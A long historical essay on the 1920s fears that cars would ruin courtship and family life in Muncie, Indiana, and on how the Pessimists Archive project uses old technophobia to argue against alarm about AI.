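# The 1920s Moral Panic over Cars and Its Use to Dismiss Fears of AI

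## What people in the 1920s feared cars would do to courtship and family life

In the mid-1920s the juvenile court judge in Muncie, Indiana, said that the automobile had become a "house of prostitution on wheels". The phrase appeared in *Middletown* (1929), Robert and Helen Lynd's sociological study of the town, and has come to stand for a wider fear at the time that cars would ruin courtship and pull families apart. People who think the alarm about artificial intelligence is overdone often cite such fears. Pessimists Archive, a project in which Louis Anslow republishes old warnings about new technologies, uses them to argue that worries about AI repeat a familiar mistake.

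Such an episode is usually called a moral panic, meaning public alarm that treats a person, group or thing as a threat to society's values and is out of proportion to the harm it does. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term standard in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a book about how British newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside towns in 1964. Calling a fear a moral panic requires some idea of how much harm the feared thing did. For cars and courtship, that means asking what evidence people had at the time. Much of the evidence that later writers quote comes from Muncie.

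### The Middletown study

Muncie was a fast-growing factory town of about 37,000 people when the Lynds chose it to study what industry had done to ordinary American life. They called it Middletown in print. Five investigators spent fifty months there, according to *The Lynds Revisited*, a reassessment of the work by the historian Richard Jensen. They attended meetings of all sorts, interviewed residents in 1924 and 1925, read documents and handed out questionnaires. The Institute of Social and Religious Research in New York, a body with Protestant missionary roots, funded the study. The Lynds sorted their findings under six headings borrowed from anthropology, including making a home, using leisure and engaging in religious practices, and the car appears under several of them.

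To measure change, the Lynds compared Muncie in 1924–25 with Muncie around 1890. They had no survey from 1890, so they reconstructed the earlier town from newspapers, local organisations' records, two diaries and older residents' memories. Jensen criticises the result as a "mythic preindustrial past", full of contented craftsmen and lively arts, against which almost anything in the 1920s would look like decline.

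He also doubts that the town was typical. The Lynds wanted a place with few immigrants and few Black residents, so that differences between communities would not obscure the effects of industry. Muncie had very few immigrants. In 1930, 88 per cent of its people were white with two American-born parents, compared with 34 per cent in Detroit and 28 per cent in Chicago. Its Black population was slightly larger than usual for the Midwest, so the Lynds left Black residents out of the study. *Middletown*'s evidence on cars and courtship therefore comes from white, mostly native-born families in one Indiana town.

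Cars had spread quickly in Middletown. The first appeared in 1900, and by the end of 1923 the Lynds counted 6,221 passenger cars, or roughly two for every three families. Macmillan's *American Voices*, which reprints this passage, wrongly describes Middletown as a composite of several communities. Owning a car had become, in the Lynds' words, "an accepted essential of normal living".

### Courtship before and after the car

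In the older middle-class custom of calling, a young man visited a young woman at her home, where they talked under the eye of her family or a chaperone. *Automobile in American Life*, a College Board lesson for history teachers, describes this custom and the mobility and privacy that the car added to courtship. In the new kind of courtship, called dating, couples went out together, away from family supervision.

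Frederick Lewis Allen, a magazine editor, published *Only Yesterday*, a bestselling history of the decade, in 1931. Its chapter *The Revolution in Manners and Morals* describes how cars let young people escape supervision by both their families and their neighbours. A couple in a car had no parent or chaperone sitting in the next room. Allen took from the Lynds the example of boys and girls who would jump into a car on the spur of the moment, without asking anyone's permission, and drive to a dance in a town twenty miles away, where nobody knew them. At home a girl's reputation depended partly on who saw her and with whom, and that check on her behaviour did not work among strangers.

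An open car was a poor place to spend an evening in an Indiana winter, and anyone walking past could look in. Allen described the closed car, with its roof and glass windows, as in effect a room, protected from the weather, which a couple could use at any hour and move at will to a dark side road or a country lane. By his figures, hardly more than 10 per cent of the cars produced in the United States in 1919 were closed. The share reached 43 per cent in 1924 and 82.8 per cent in 1927.

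Those figures are shares of each year's production, and cars last for years. If fewer than half of new cars were closed even in 1924, most cars on the road while the Lynds were in Muncie were probably open. The closed car, Allen's movable room, was still spreading during their fieldwork and became normal only afterwards, so the judge was talking about a town where the change was still under way.

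Supervision had also been loosening before the closed car. Allen writes that under the pre-war code, boys and girls had a good deal of freedom together and chaperones were almost nominal, on the understanding that well-brought-up young people would not take advantage. Citing F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *This Side of Paradise*, he says the "petting party" was already current by 1916, and he calls it an indoor sport. A novel is weak evidence of what most people did, but if the date is roughly right, young people had started petting without the closed car.

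### What the judge's remark was about

In his book, Allen puts the remark right after he describes the closed car as a private room. Many people must have read it there, and they would naturally have taken it as a comment on young couples.

The Lynds used the phrase "house of prostitution on wheels" in a different context, a discussion of marriage in which they counted Muncie's brothels. The town had twenty-five in 1890. By 1925 people told the Lynds of only two or three, furtive places that moved about and served working-class customers. The Lynds warned against concluding that the town had grown more respectable. They called a comparison with 1890 "fruitless" because the car had become a "house of prostitution on wheels". They put the phrase in quotation marks, as somebody else's words, and this report relies on Allen's account to identify the speaker as the juvenile court judge.

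The remark began as an explanation of a statistic. The judge may have meant that paid sex had moved from brothels into cars. He may instead have meant, harshly, that unpaid sex between young people had replaced paid sex, which is perhaps more likely because he judged juveniles. Either way, he was describing where illicit sex in Muncie now took place. He was not predicting the end of courtship or the family in that sentence, so quoting it as a prophecy gives it a meaning it did not have in the book.

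The history of Muncie's brothels gives some reason to doubt this explanation. *The Gas Boom, Sex Work, and Muncie's Urban Economy* (Cory Balkenbusch, 2023) traces the trade to the discovery of natural gas in the 1880s, which brought factories, single working men, saloons and boarding houses to the south side of town. For years the police raided the brothels, the courts fined the women who ran them, and the city kept the money and let them reopen. In January 1896 south side residents organised against the brothels, and by March a local newspaper reported that the best-known houses had shut. Several of the owners stayed in town, and the trade continued on other streets until reformers drove it underground in the early twentieth century.

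The first car reached Muncie four years after the closures of 1896, so reformers had begun to push the brothels out of sight before cars could have competed with them. Much of the fall from twenty-five brothels to two or three may have had nothing to do with driving. The judge could still be right, since the trade had to go somewhere and cars were convenient, but the brothel count alone gives his idea little support.

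Balkenbusch's history also includes earlier versions of the same suspicion. In the 1890s respectable people distrusted boarding houses because unmarried men and women slept under one roof. A theater opposite the county courthouse had curtained "wine rooms" where women encouraged clients to buy drinks and other services. Newspapers at first saw them as a sign that Muncie was becoming a proper city, but by 1900 the rooms were a public scandal. The wine rooms show that some of these suspicions were well founded.

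Like the Indiana judge, the decade's moralists in general compared cars to brothels, calling them "brothels on wheels," according to Peter Ling's *Sex and the Automobile in the Jazz Age*. Ling treats mass motoring as only one of several changes that made sex outside marriage easier.

### Nineteen cases out of thirty

Allen printed the judge's remark beside a figure from his court. In one year, the court recorded a place of offence for thirty girls charged with "sex crimes", and for nineteen of them it was a car.

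That is 63 per cent, but of only thirty cases. If they were a random sample from some larger group of offences, the true share for that group could plausibly lie anywhere between about 45 and 78 per cent. The more serious problem is that they were not a random sample. A girl got into these records because somebody caught or reported her and then wrote down where it had happened. A policeman can walk up to a car parked in a lane more easily than he can walk into an empty house, so cars may be over-represented. It's also possible to argue that they are under-represented, because couples who had driven two towns away were out of reach of the Muncie police. We can't tell from the figure which is right.

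The court figure also starts from girls already in trouble and gives the share who had been in a car, whereas parents who worried about cars wanted to know how likely a daughter was to come to harm if she went out in one. Working that out would require knowing how many girls went driving with boys in Muncie that year and came home without incident, and nobody counted them. The town had more than six thousand cars, so the nineteen recorded offences come to about one for every 330 cars. The court certainly did not hear of everything, but that is a small basis for general alarm.

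The gap that matters most for the argument is the lack of figures from before the car. If as many girls had got into the same kind of trouble in barns, buggies and back parlours in the 1880s, then the car changed little besides the location. If hardly any had, then the car, or something that came in with it, made a real difference. Nineteen out of thirty is equally consistent with both possibilities. No comparable court record from the 1880s could settle the question, because the first juvenile court in the United States opened in Chicago only in 1899, a year before Muncie saw its first car.

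The judge did have grounds for what he said. Of the girls in his court whose cases named a place, more than half had been in a car, and a man who heard those cases every week would reasonably conclude that cars were where this sort of thing happened. But his view of the town was bound to be dark, since the girls who drove to a dance and home again never appeared in front of him.

### Quarrels, Sunday dinners and family drives

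The Lynds had better evidence on family life, because they asked people directly. They gave high-school pupils in the three upper years a list of twelve possible sources of disagreement with their parents. The 348 boys who answered put "use of the automobile" fifth, and the 382 girls put it fourth. The Lynds took this as a hint that the car might be an increasing "decentralizing agent", drawing family members away from one another.

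The answers are fair but modest evidence, since boys had at least four worse quarrels with their parents and girls had three. They also don't show what the arguments were about. A father who objected to where his daughter was parked on Saturday night and a father who wanted the car himself had different reasons to argue, but both would count as disagreeing over its use. Jensen's summary of the Lynds combines the two disputes, describing young people who fought their parents for control of the car and then used it for "petting and sex crimes".

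Cars also disrupted family meals. The long Sunday dinner at noon, standard a generation earlier, was disappearing, and in the warmer half of the year families often ate a quick supper so that everyone could go out in the car. But they often went out together, and many parents in Muncie justified the expense as a way of holding the family together. Jensen complains that the Lynds "skipped over their evidence" that motoring brought families closer, though he acknowledges that they noticed the growth of holidays by car.

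Films, as well as cars, may have changed how families spent their evenings. The Lynds described both as inventions that had "added new dimensions to the city's leisure". In both the business class and the working class, children went to the cinema without their parents more often than family members went in all other combinations put together. A sixteen-year-old's evening out might well involve both the cinema and the car, so it would be hard to say which was the reason for leaving the house.

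People also worried about what cars would do to family finances. The Lynds reported that buyers paid for between 75 and 90 per cent of cars in instalments, and that a man earning $35 a week often planned to spend one week's pay each month on his car, nearly a quarter of his income. Jensen went back to the household budgets at the end of the Lynds' book and found a much smaller burden. Just under half of the working-class families owned a car, and those families spent an average of 9 per cent of their yearly income on buying and running it. The Lynds also suggested that people were mortgaging their homes to buy cars, but by their own figures, workers with cars were no more likely to have a mortgage than workers without them.

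Jensen's explanation is that the Lynds disliked what industry and advertising were doing to the town and saw the car as a prime example. He calls their view of it "narrow and jaundiced", though he is plainly fonder of the car than they were, which may color his own reading. Still, the Lynds' own budget figures do not support their text. That is a reason for some caution about their more anecdotal passages, including those on courtship, which cannot be checked against any table in the appendix. Some of their findings in the same pages also fit badly with any story of collapse. The Lynds still found a strong taboo on sex before marriage, though a weaker one among the young, and the younger generation was marrying earlier than its parents had.

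### How general the alarm was

Outside Muncie, the car usually came up as one item in a longer complaint about the young. Allen's chapter recounts many of the stories that went round, about daughters from good homes who got drunk and drove about with men at four in the morning, and girls who slipped away from well-run dances to sit in parked cars. Parents lay awake over "cigarettes and gin and all-night automobile rides". Allen writes about this ironically, so it is hard to judge how many households were really in uproar. He also says that in plenty of communities nice girls did not behave this way.

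The organised campaigns he describes mostly had targets other than the car. The president of the University of Florida blamed the Devil for low-cut gowns and short skirts. A committee in Philadelphia polled more than a thousand clergymen and designed a "moral gown" with a hem seven and a half inches from the floor. Legislators in Utah, Virginia and Ohio introduced bills to limit how much ankle or throat a woman could show. If the 1920s had a moral panic in Cohen's sense, with public figures denouncing and legislators drafting remedies, it was about young women's behaviour as a whole, and the car was one place where that behaviour happened.

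People had also complained about cars for quite different reasons. In 1906 Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said that nothing had done more than the automobile to spread socialistic feeling, because it offered "a picture of the arrogance of wealth". *The Big Change* (Allen, 1952), a history, sets his remark beside what two women of small means told the Lynds' investigators in Muncie less than twenty years later. One, who had nine children, said, "We'd rather do without clothes than give up the car." The other said, "I'll go without food before I'll see us give up the car."

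Reactions like these were at least as typical of the decade as the judge's. Writers who deplored the car often drove one, and several of the worried commentators in *Automobile*, a teaching collection from America in Class, admit to having given in. The collection also includes W. P. Eaton's 1923 line about the need to "conquer this machine which appears to have conquered us". Much of the worry was about traffic and road deaths, not morals.

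Even the clergy were divided over the car. The Lynds reported that Sunday outings were keeping people in Muncie away from church, a claim that Jensen repeats with the word "supposedly". Yet in a 1921 poll, which the America in Class collection also cites, most of the clergymen who replied thought the car had on the whole been an "ally to the church". Those who replied may not have been typical of those who did not. Most new cars in 1921 were also probably still open, so the replies are better evidence about church attendance than about what couples did in cars. They do show that a minister with a professional interest in both Sunday attendance and the morals of the young could still welcome the car. An Episcopal minister said in the same year that if people had lost anything because of the car, "the fault is in ourselves".

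## Which of the fears about cars came true

People who feared for courtship and the family in the 1920s made at least three claims: that cars would change how young couples courted, that cars would loosen sexual morals, and that the family would break down as a result. Each claim could be true even if the next was false. Many people also feared that cars would kill them, but those who retell the story of the judge in Muncie tend to leave that fear out.

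### Courtship

By the time the Lynds finished their interviews, dating had almost completely replaced calling among the middle class, according to the historian Beth Bailey (2004) in *From Front Porch to Back Seat*. She retells a joke from about 1924 in which a young man comes to call on a city girl and finds her with her hat on. He expected to sit in her parlour and perhaps hear her play the piano, but she expected him to take her out, and he presumably paid.

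John Heitmann, a historian of the car, concludes in *Sex in the Back Seat* that the change also shifted power from women to men. Under the old custom, the invitation came from the woman's side. A daughter could ask for a particular visitor, but her mother decided whether to admit him. Once couples went out, the man had the car and did the asking. Heitmann doubts that mothers ever had quite as much control as the etiquette implied, since young couples could always find a carriage, a wood or a haystack.

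Parents who feared losing their say over courtship were therefore right. It is harder to judge whether their daughters were worse off. *Dating*, an encyclopedia article, draws on the historian Kathy Peiss to argue that working-class women gained a good deal. They let men pay for dinner and the theatre and spent their own small wages on clothes and cosmetics. Men whom a mother would have turned away also got a chance to date.

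Sources disagree about how much the car changed courtship. Evelyn Duvall declared in a 1956 textbook for teenagers that the car had changed it. Peter Ling disagrees, in a passage of his article that the blog post *Autos* (2012) reprints. Calling required a parlour, and most working-class families lived in a few crowded rooms. Everyone in a poor household had to earn, so nobody had time to chaperone. In Ling's account, working-class young people went out because they had nowhere to sit at home, and they were dating before the middle class took it up. *Beth Bailey's Front Porch to Back Seat* (2013), a reader's notes on Bailey's book, puts the start of the shift in the 1890s. By 1914 the respectable *Ladies' Home Journal* could print "dating" in quotation marks without explaining it.

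That is too early for the car to have started the change, and the encyclopedia article calls its role "somewhat exaggerated". The argument works better for New York than for Muncie, though. A couple in a big city could walk to a café or a cinema, but young people in a small town had to travel if they wanted to dance among strangers. The same article acknowledges that cars let people look for partners over a wider area, especially in the country and the suburbs. In *The Measurement of Social Change in Middletown*, Theodore Caplow reports that when he and his colleagues restudied Muncie in the late 1970s, teenagers' social life still depended on getting the family car.

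### Sexual morals

The best evidence on what people did, rather than what they said about one another, comes from Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University. He and his staff interviewed nearly 6,000 women for *Sexual Behavior in the Human Female* (1953). Time magazine's cover story on the book reported that one in seven unmarried women born in the 1890s had had intercourse by age 25, compared with more than one in three of those born in the following decade. Kinsey dated the change to around the end of the First World War. In an Associated Press report on the book, Blakeslee (1953) added that women's habits had changed little since the 1920s.

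Kinsey's sample was a poor cross-section of the country, so his percentages can't be read as national rates. All the women were white volunteers, and 75 per cent had been to college, against 13 per cent of women nationally. Women who had left school after the lower grades made up 37 per cent of the population but only 3 per cent of his sample. Comparing one decade's women with the next is safer, because he recruited both groups in much the same way. The older women had grown up under a stricter code and may have concealed more, but a jump from one in seven to more than one in three is probably too big for concealment alone to explain.

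The moralists were right that behaviour was changing. Kinsey asked 983 women where they had had sex before marriage. Heitmann reports that slightly more of it took place in the woman's or the man's home than in cars, and that cars, the outdoors, and hotels or rented rooms were nearly equally common. Lehmiller (2016), in *Sex in Parked Cars*, cites Kinsey's finding that 41 per cent of the women who had had premarital sex had done so in a car at least once.

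Cars were probably over-represented among the cases that reached the Muncie judge. They accounted for 63 per cent of those cases, but if one occasion were picked at random from the history of each of Kinsey's women, no more than 41 per cent could have been in a car. However, the girls in court were younger than most of Kinsey's women and less likely to have a room of their own.

Kinsey concluded that the importance of the car as a place for sex had "more than doubled in the thirty years covered by the sample". He added that the buggy seemed to have served the same purpose in earlier generations. Car makers certainly knew that customers might want to use their cars this way. Heitmann describes front seats that folded back into beds, including a six-foot bed for two in the 1925 Jewett. The makers could say that the beds were for camping, and some buyers no doubt used them for that.

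None of this shows that cars caused the rise in premarital sex. Cars would have made up a larger share of the places where couples had sex even if the amount of sex had stayed the same, because couples swapped buggies and haystacks for back seats. The timing also counts against cars as the main cause. Closed cars became the normal kind only in the late 1920s, and if they had been causing the change, premarital sex should have kept rising steeply as they replaced open cars, but according to Blakeslee's report it levelled off.

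Frederick Lewis Allen, who did much to spread the judge's remark, counted the car as only one of seven influences. The others listed in *The Revolution in Manners and Morals* were disillusion after the war, the new status of women, Freud's ideas, prohibition, the sex and confession magazines, and films. Allen thought none of the seven "could alone have changed to any great degree the folkways of America". Two million American soldiers had been to France and come back with different standards. Women had won the vote in 1920 and were taking jobs and apartments of their own. Prohibition closed the saloons, where men had drunk with other men, and speakeasies that served both sexes took their place. One confession magazine, *True-Story*, went from 300,000 readers in 1923 to almost two million in 1926.

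He quotes a sixteen-year-old girl who said that love scenes in films made couples want to get up and leave. She had once left with a boy before the end, and, she said, "We took a ride." It would be hard to divide the responsibility for that evening between the film and the car, since the film gave them the idea and they had the car to go to.

Allen's list of seven causes is a journalist's judgment from 1931, not based on measurement, and it could hide the fact that one or two of them caused most of the change. But later writers who looked at the question mostly agree with him about the car. Ling treats mass motoring as one change among several, and Heitmann says the car was "far from the cause" of the shift, which he tentatively ties to the war and the disillusion that followed. Time listed the causes Kinsey had cited and then some of its own, and cars were on neither list.

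### The family

A rising divorce rate, probably the first evidence anyone would look for, would not prove that cars had ruined the family, or even that marriages had got worse. People also divorce more when the law makes it easier or when wives can support themselves, and some couples who stay together are miserable. To blame the car, one would also need to find that couples who courted in cars divorced more often than similar couples who courted in parlours. That comparison became almost impossible once nearly everyone courted the new way. Marriage figures are also hard to interpret, since people may marry later because they can't afford a house.

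The evidence from Muncie is more direct, because Caplow's team asked about family life there half a century after the Lynds. The team ran thirteen surveys in the town between 1976 and 1979. The Christian Science Monitor's *The myth of family decline*, a researcher's own account of the work, reports more family solidarity than in the 1920s, closer communication between husbands and wives, and a smaller gap between the generations. *In mid-America, researchers find family values holding strong*, the same newspaper's review of the team's book, says parents were also spending more time with their children. A sex shop had opened on the downtown mall, but Caplow found "no corresponding revolution in sexual norms". The old rules still applied, though they were enforced somewhat less strictly.

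Nearly everyone in Muncie thought the American family was in crisis but was pleased to find that their own was better than the typical one, though they can't all have been right.

The restudy is seriously limited as a test of what cars did because it starts from the Lynds' own fieldwork, when cars were already common in Muncie. Any harm that cars had done by then is part of the baseline. The surveys are better evidence against the forecast that things would keep getting worse, which is the part of the alarm that people now quote as foolish.

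They also stopped in 1979. *Changes in Families and Family Values* (Smith, 1997) describes how marriage, households and childbearing were transformed over the previous generation, leaving the family of the 1990s fundamentally different. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives both sides of the dispute about decline, noting that death once left as many children with a single parent as divorce later did, but that far fewer people now accept a duty to stay in a disappointing marriage. It's not impossible that the car began these changes by weakening parents' hold on courtship, and that the rest took fifty years to follow. But a prediction allowed fifty years to come true is very hard to refute, and a great deal else happened to American families in the meantime.

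Whether the fears came true also depends on what counts as ruin. To a juvenile court judge in 1925, sex between unmarried people was itself the harm, and by that standard things did get worse. Many readers now would judge it differently. About three-quarters of the women Kinsey interviewed who had had premarital sex said they had no regrets, and 46 per cent had slept only with their fiancé. Survey data can't settle which standard is correct.

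Some of the harm was real by either standard, though. Blakeslee reported that 476 of the 2,094 women in Kinsey's study who had had premarital affairs had become pregnant, or nearly one in four. An unmarried girl who became pregnant in the 1920s could expect to suffer heavily for it, so a father had reason to worry when his daughter was out in somebody's car, whatever he thought about chastity. Venereal disease was much rarer, at 44 cases among the 1,753 women whom Kinsey's team asked.

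### Deaths on the road

Car deaths in the United States rose from 15,000 in 1922 to 33,000 in 1930. A large share of those killed were pedestrians, especially the young and the old. The death figures come from Heitmann's *My Porsche 911, Part I* (2009), a blog page that includes a long extract from his book on the car in American life.

City people were furious about cars. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, by the historian Peter Norton, describes streets where, by law and custom, anyone could walk anywhere and children played in the roadway. Most people saw the driver as the intruder. A New York traffic judge said in 1923, "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all." Juries tended to make the motorist pay regardless of who was at fault. When the police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the road, some women hit the officers with parasols.

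In 1923 campaigners in Cincinnati proposed a law to require every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car makers rallied enough support to defeat it, as Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* recounts, largely from an interview with Norton. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that bad publicity about casualties could bring "almost unbearable restrictions", and he wanted city people persuaded that streets were for vehicles.

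To persuade the public, the industry mocked people who crossed where they liked as "jaywalkers", a jay being a loud idiot. Scientific American credits car makers with inventing the word, but newspapers had used it before the First World War, so car makers more likely popularized it. The American Automobile Association also became the leading supplier of safety lessons to schools in the 1920s and promoted the patrols that kept children out of the road. According to Norton, the industry and its allies had redefined the city street as a place for cars by 1930.

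Norton argues that a deliberate campaign pushed pedestrians off the street, and that this was neither natural progress nor the choice of a democratic majority. His evidence for the campaign is strong, but he relies a good deal on judges, editors and people who wrote to newspapers, who were probably the angriest about cars. Millions of Americans were buying cars in the same years, and each new driver had a reason to want pedestrians out of the way. Teaching children to stay on the sidewalk must also have saved some of their lives, even if it gave up their claim to the street.

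Restrictions on cars themselves came much later, in 1966, when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets those standards, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. The agency was evaluating its own field, and the estimate counts equipment that manufacturers had begun fitting before any rule required it, so the law alone must have saved fewer lives.

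The death rate had also been falling for decades before Congress acted. Americans drove roughly 206 billion miles in 1930, so Heitmann's 33,000 deaths come to about 16 for every 100 million miles. By 1966 the rate had fallen to about 5.5, thanks to better roads, more experienced drivers and other changes. In 2025 it was 1.10, the second lowest since NHTSA's present series began in 1975, according to the agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Brian Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a further fall to 1.02 in the first half of 2026.

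The death rate per mile driven is therefore more than 90 per cent lower than it was in 1930. But Americans drive so much more that the number of deaths has not fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts it at 36,640, about 11 per cent more than in 1930, in a population nearly three times as large.

### How far "moral panic" fits

The term "moral panic" fits best where people treated a change in manners as the end of civilisation. According to Time, Kinsey observed that many people thought petting was a modern American invention and a sign of moral bankruptcy, though their grandparents had done it under names such as bundling, spooning and sparking. Four in five of the women he studied who were born in the 1890s had petted. People who thought the back seat would destroy the family were frightened out of proportion to anything they knew,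 and their prediction did not come true over the next fifty years, at least in Muncie.

The label "moral panic" fits the narrower worries less well. Parents who expected to lose control of courtship did lose it, and an accurate forecast is not a panic merely because later generations liked the result. Those who blamed cars for the new sexual morals made the ordinary mistake of attributing too much of a real change to one cause.

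The term "moral panic" is wrong for road deaths, because the danger was as bad as people said. If anything, the public response was too weak. Cincinnati did not adopt the proposed speed limiters, and federal standards for cars were still more than forty years away.

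## How Pessimists Archive uses old fears to argue about AI

Pessimists Archive started as a Twitter feed on which Louis Anslow posted old newspaper complaints about bicycles, cars and other inventions. Jason Feifer, who edits Entrepreneur magazine, came across it in 2016 and contacted Anslow. They turned it into a podcast with Feifer as host, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *Pessimists Archive* (2019), an admiring profile. The podcast had an episode on the horseless carriage by October 2017, when MetaFilter's *The best antidote to fear of the new is looking back* (2017) listed it along with episodes on the Walkman, umbrellas and chess.

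Feifer explains in *What I learned when I changed my brand* that the name put people off: when listeners recommended the show to friends, the friends thought it sounded like "a bummer". The podcast had its new name by February 2021, when Quill Podcasting reviewed it in *Build For Tomorrow (formerly Pessimists Archive)* (2021). Anslow kept the old name for a website of clippings and an email newsletter.

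Anslow says he aims to educate people about the history of technophobia and moral panics. On its website, Pessimists Archive calls a look back at old fears the "best antidote to fear of the new". It also says debates about technology should avoid "incumbent protectionism", meaning attempts by established businesses to keep a newcomer out. Its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

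Both men have ties to groups with similar aims. In 2024 the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that promotes new technologies, listed them as fellows. HumanProgress, a site run by the libertarian Cato Institute, republishes the newsletter's posts. These ties are a reason to expect a collection of cases in which the worriers were wrong, and Feifer described his own show as being about "how naysayers throughout history are proven wrong". The ties don't make the clippings false, and anyone can check them against the original newspapers.

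### What the project has published about cars

The podcast episode is the fullest treatment. Feifer had assumed that city people would have welcomed the car, since horses left 500 tons of manure a day on the streets of New York. He found that they shouted "get a horse" at drivers, and that farmers strung wires across the roads. He says the fears were "rooted in varying degrees of reality" and the environmental ones were "very real". He has less patience with a Princeton dean who warned in 1925 that the car would make young people take the moral code lightly and would cheapen the home. "That guy needs to relax," Feifer says. He doesn't discuss the warning further, because the episode is about the years when cars were brand new.

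The dean reappeared a year later in a Washington Post article, *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (Feifer, 2018), which recounts his complaint that young people could now drive somewhere other than church on a Sunday, unchaperoned. Feifer answers that new things rarely replace old ones entirely, since people drive to church and to other places too. This is the closest the project comes to using the courtship fears in an argument about the present, but the article criticizes alarm over phones and social media and doesn't discuss AI.

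Three Pessimists Archive newsletter items deal with cars. *Horseless Brain (1904)*, sent out in 2021, describes a debate in Paris over whether fast driving would send motorists insane. *Plane Stupid (1928)*, an undated item from the Covid pandemic, presents a New York Times article that likened doubts about aeroplanes to earlier doubts about cars. *Horses Were Self Driving*, also undated, came after Elon Musk shared one of the project's clippings in a post.

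The last two items and the podcast use the same warning from 1896. Alfred Sennett told British scientists that driving a car would take more attention than driving a carriage, because the driver would not have the horse's intelligence to help him. The project does connect cars with AI here, since it analysed the 1928 article for Argo AI, which was developing self-driving cars. Sennett's warning is an odd choice for an archive of mistaken fears, because he was right. Drivers have had to watch the road ever since, and Feifer himself presents the driverless car as a way to regain what people lost when they gave up the horse.

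None of these pieces quotes the Muncie judge or compares the fear about courtship to a fear about AI. Anslow has posted clippings on social media for about ten years, so he may have shared the remark there, but Pessimists Archive doesn't visibly use it to argue about AI. Much of the project's material on love and morals is about machines other than cars. Its bicycle page includes the charge that cycling was destroying women's morals, and its newsletter has reprinted an 1884 complaint about lovers on the telephone.

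Reason's *'Mobile Brothels' Could Be Enabled by Self-Driving Cars* mocks newspapers for worrying about what passengers might do in driverless cars before anyone could buy one. It quotes a New York Post headline about "brothels on wheels", which is almost the judge's phrase. Fortune's *Super Bowl ad against Tesla self-driving tech echoes earliest fears about cars* (2023) compares fears about safety instead. In it, a media scholar discusses an advertisement in which Teslas run down child-sized mannequins, and recalls that early car makers also had to calm the public with advertising. Cars did run children down, so this comparison does not make the new fear look silly.

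### Anslow on AI

Anslow wrote his best-known pieces on AI in the year after ChatGPT came out. Anslow (2023), in *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years*, traces the fear of automation decade by decade. Einstein blamed machines for the distress of 1931. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had plagued people for 150 years and had always proved groundless. Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995, and Anslow points out that American employment figures had recently been the best since the 1960s. His conclusion is milder than his title, since he accepts that technology takes jobs and says the debate is about "how fast it will take them and how many it will create".

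Anslow was more critical of fears that machines will escape human control. *The Original AI Doomer* (Anslow, 2023) is about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves by feedback. In a 1959 speech, Wiener recalled that the writer Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule over people. Wiener granted that this had not happened, but said machines were now improving so fast that the catastrophe was coming nearer. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own.

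Anslow compares Wiener with two people who now give similar warnings, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anslow writes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true, any more than Butler's did, "but this time - like last time - it is different". The sarcasm is effective against Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment, but less so against his remark, in a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, that machines would do what people asked of them and not what people ought to have asked. That remark describes how a machine behaves, and it is hard to see what would count as its not coming true.

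Anslow's columns for The Daily Beast are more combative. In September 2023 he accused people who had stoked hysteria about social media of moving on to AI. That November he blamed "AI doomerism" for the brief firing of OpenAI's chief executive. In March 2024 he attacked a US State Department-funded report that recommended jail for unauthorised AI development. In July 2024 he wrote that deepfakes had not destroyed democracy, though the headline ended with "Yet".

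Several of his articles for Freethink are about bad rules more than false fears. In one, he presents a 1912 attempt to ban fake photographs as a lesson for anyone regulating AI images. In another, he recalls that the US government once classed an Apple desktop computer as a munition, and asks whether today's AI rules will look as dated. In October 2026, the Pessimists Archive newsletter covered a 1976 proof done by computer that led mathematicians to argue about what a proof was.

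Anslow does not dismiss every fear about AI. In *New Podcast*, Stephen McBride announces an interview with him for the Rational Optimist Society, a newsletter with the tagline "Optimists Make Money", and promises a discussion of "the only AI fear worth serious consideration". McBride does not name that fear or define the "Frankenstein fallacy" or the "Three P's", a framework that he credits with predicting every panic about technology in history. Such a framework would describe how people react to a technology, not whether the technology is dangerous. Still, if Anslow takes one fear seriously, he must have some way of telling it from the rest, and the interview also offers advice on predicting real risks. In another interview that McBride advertises, Anslow describes seven kinds of "deadly cynics" who he thinks hold back new technology and threaten the future of AI.

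### The weak and strong versions of the argument

Anslow mostly puts an old clipping next to a new worry and lets readers draw the conclusion. Written out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When important new technologies appeared, people predicted that they would do serious harm to society.
2. In nearly all of those cases the harm never came, or was much smaller than people had predicted.
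3. Today's fears about AI are fears of the same kind.
4. Therefore today's fears about AI are probably false.

A weaker version of this argument is that, because people have so often raised false alarms, an alarm about AI is not enough by itself, and whoever raises it should provide evidence about AI in particular. This version requires only that many past alarms were false, so it still holds if some of the old fears, such as the fear of being run over, were correct.

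The third premise puts AI in a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how a new case will turn out. The second premise gives a rate for that class. Feifer seems to have had this kind of calculation in mind in Boulder Weekly's *‘Build For Tomorrow’*, where he allows that a fear about a new technology might prove right but calls that "statistically unlikely".

Feifer's podcast had covered sixteen topics by March 2019. Suppose that all sixteen were false alarms and that AI is one more case from the same class. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, adds one to the number of false alarms and two to the number of cases, which gives a probability of 17 in 18, or about 94 per cent, that the alarm about AI is also false. But this figure depends entirely on which cases are in the class. Someone who compared AI with nuclear weapons and leaded petrol would get a very different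 rate from someone who compared it with the Walkman and the umbrella. It also matters how Feifer chose his cases. He told the Charles Koch Foundation that his ground rule was to cover only things that are now "totally settled".

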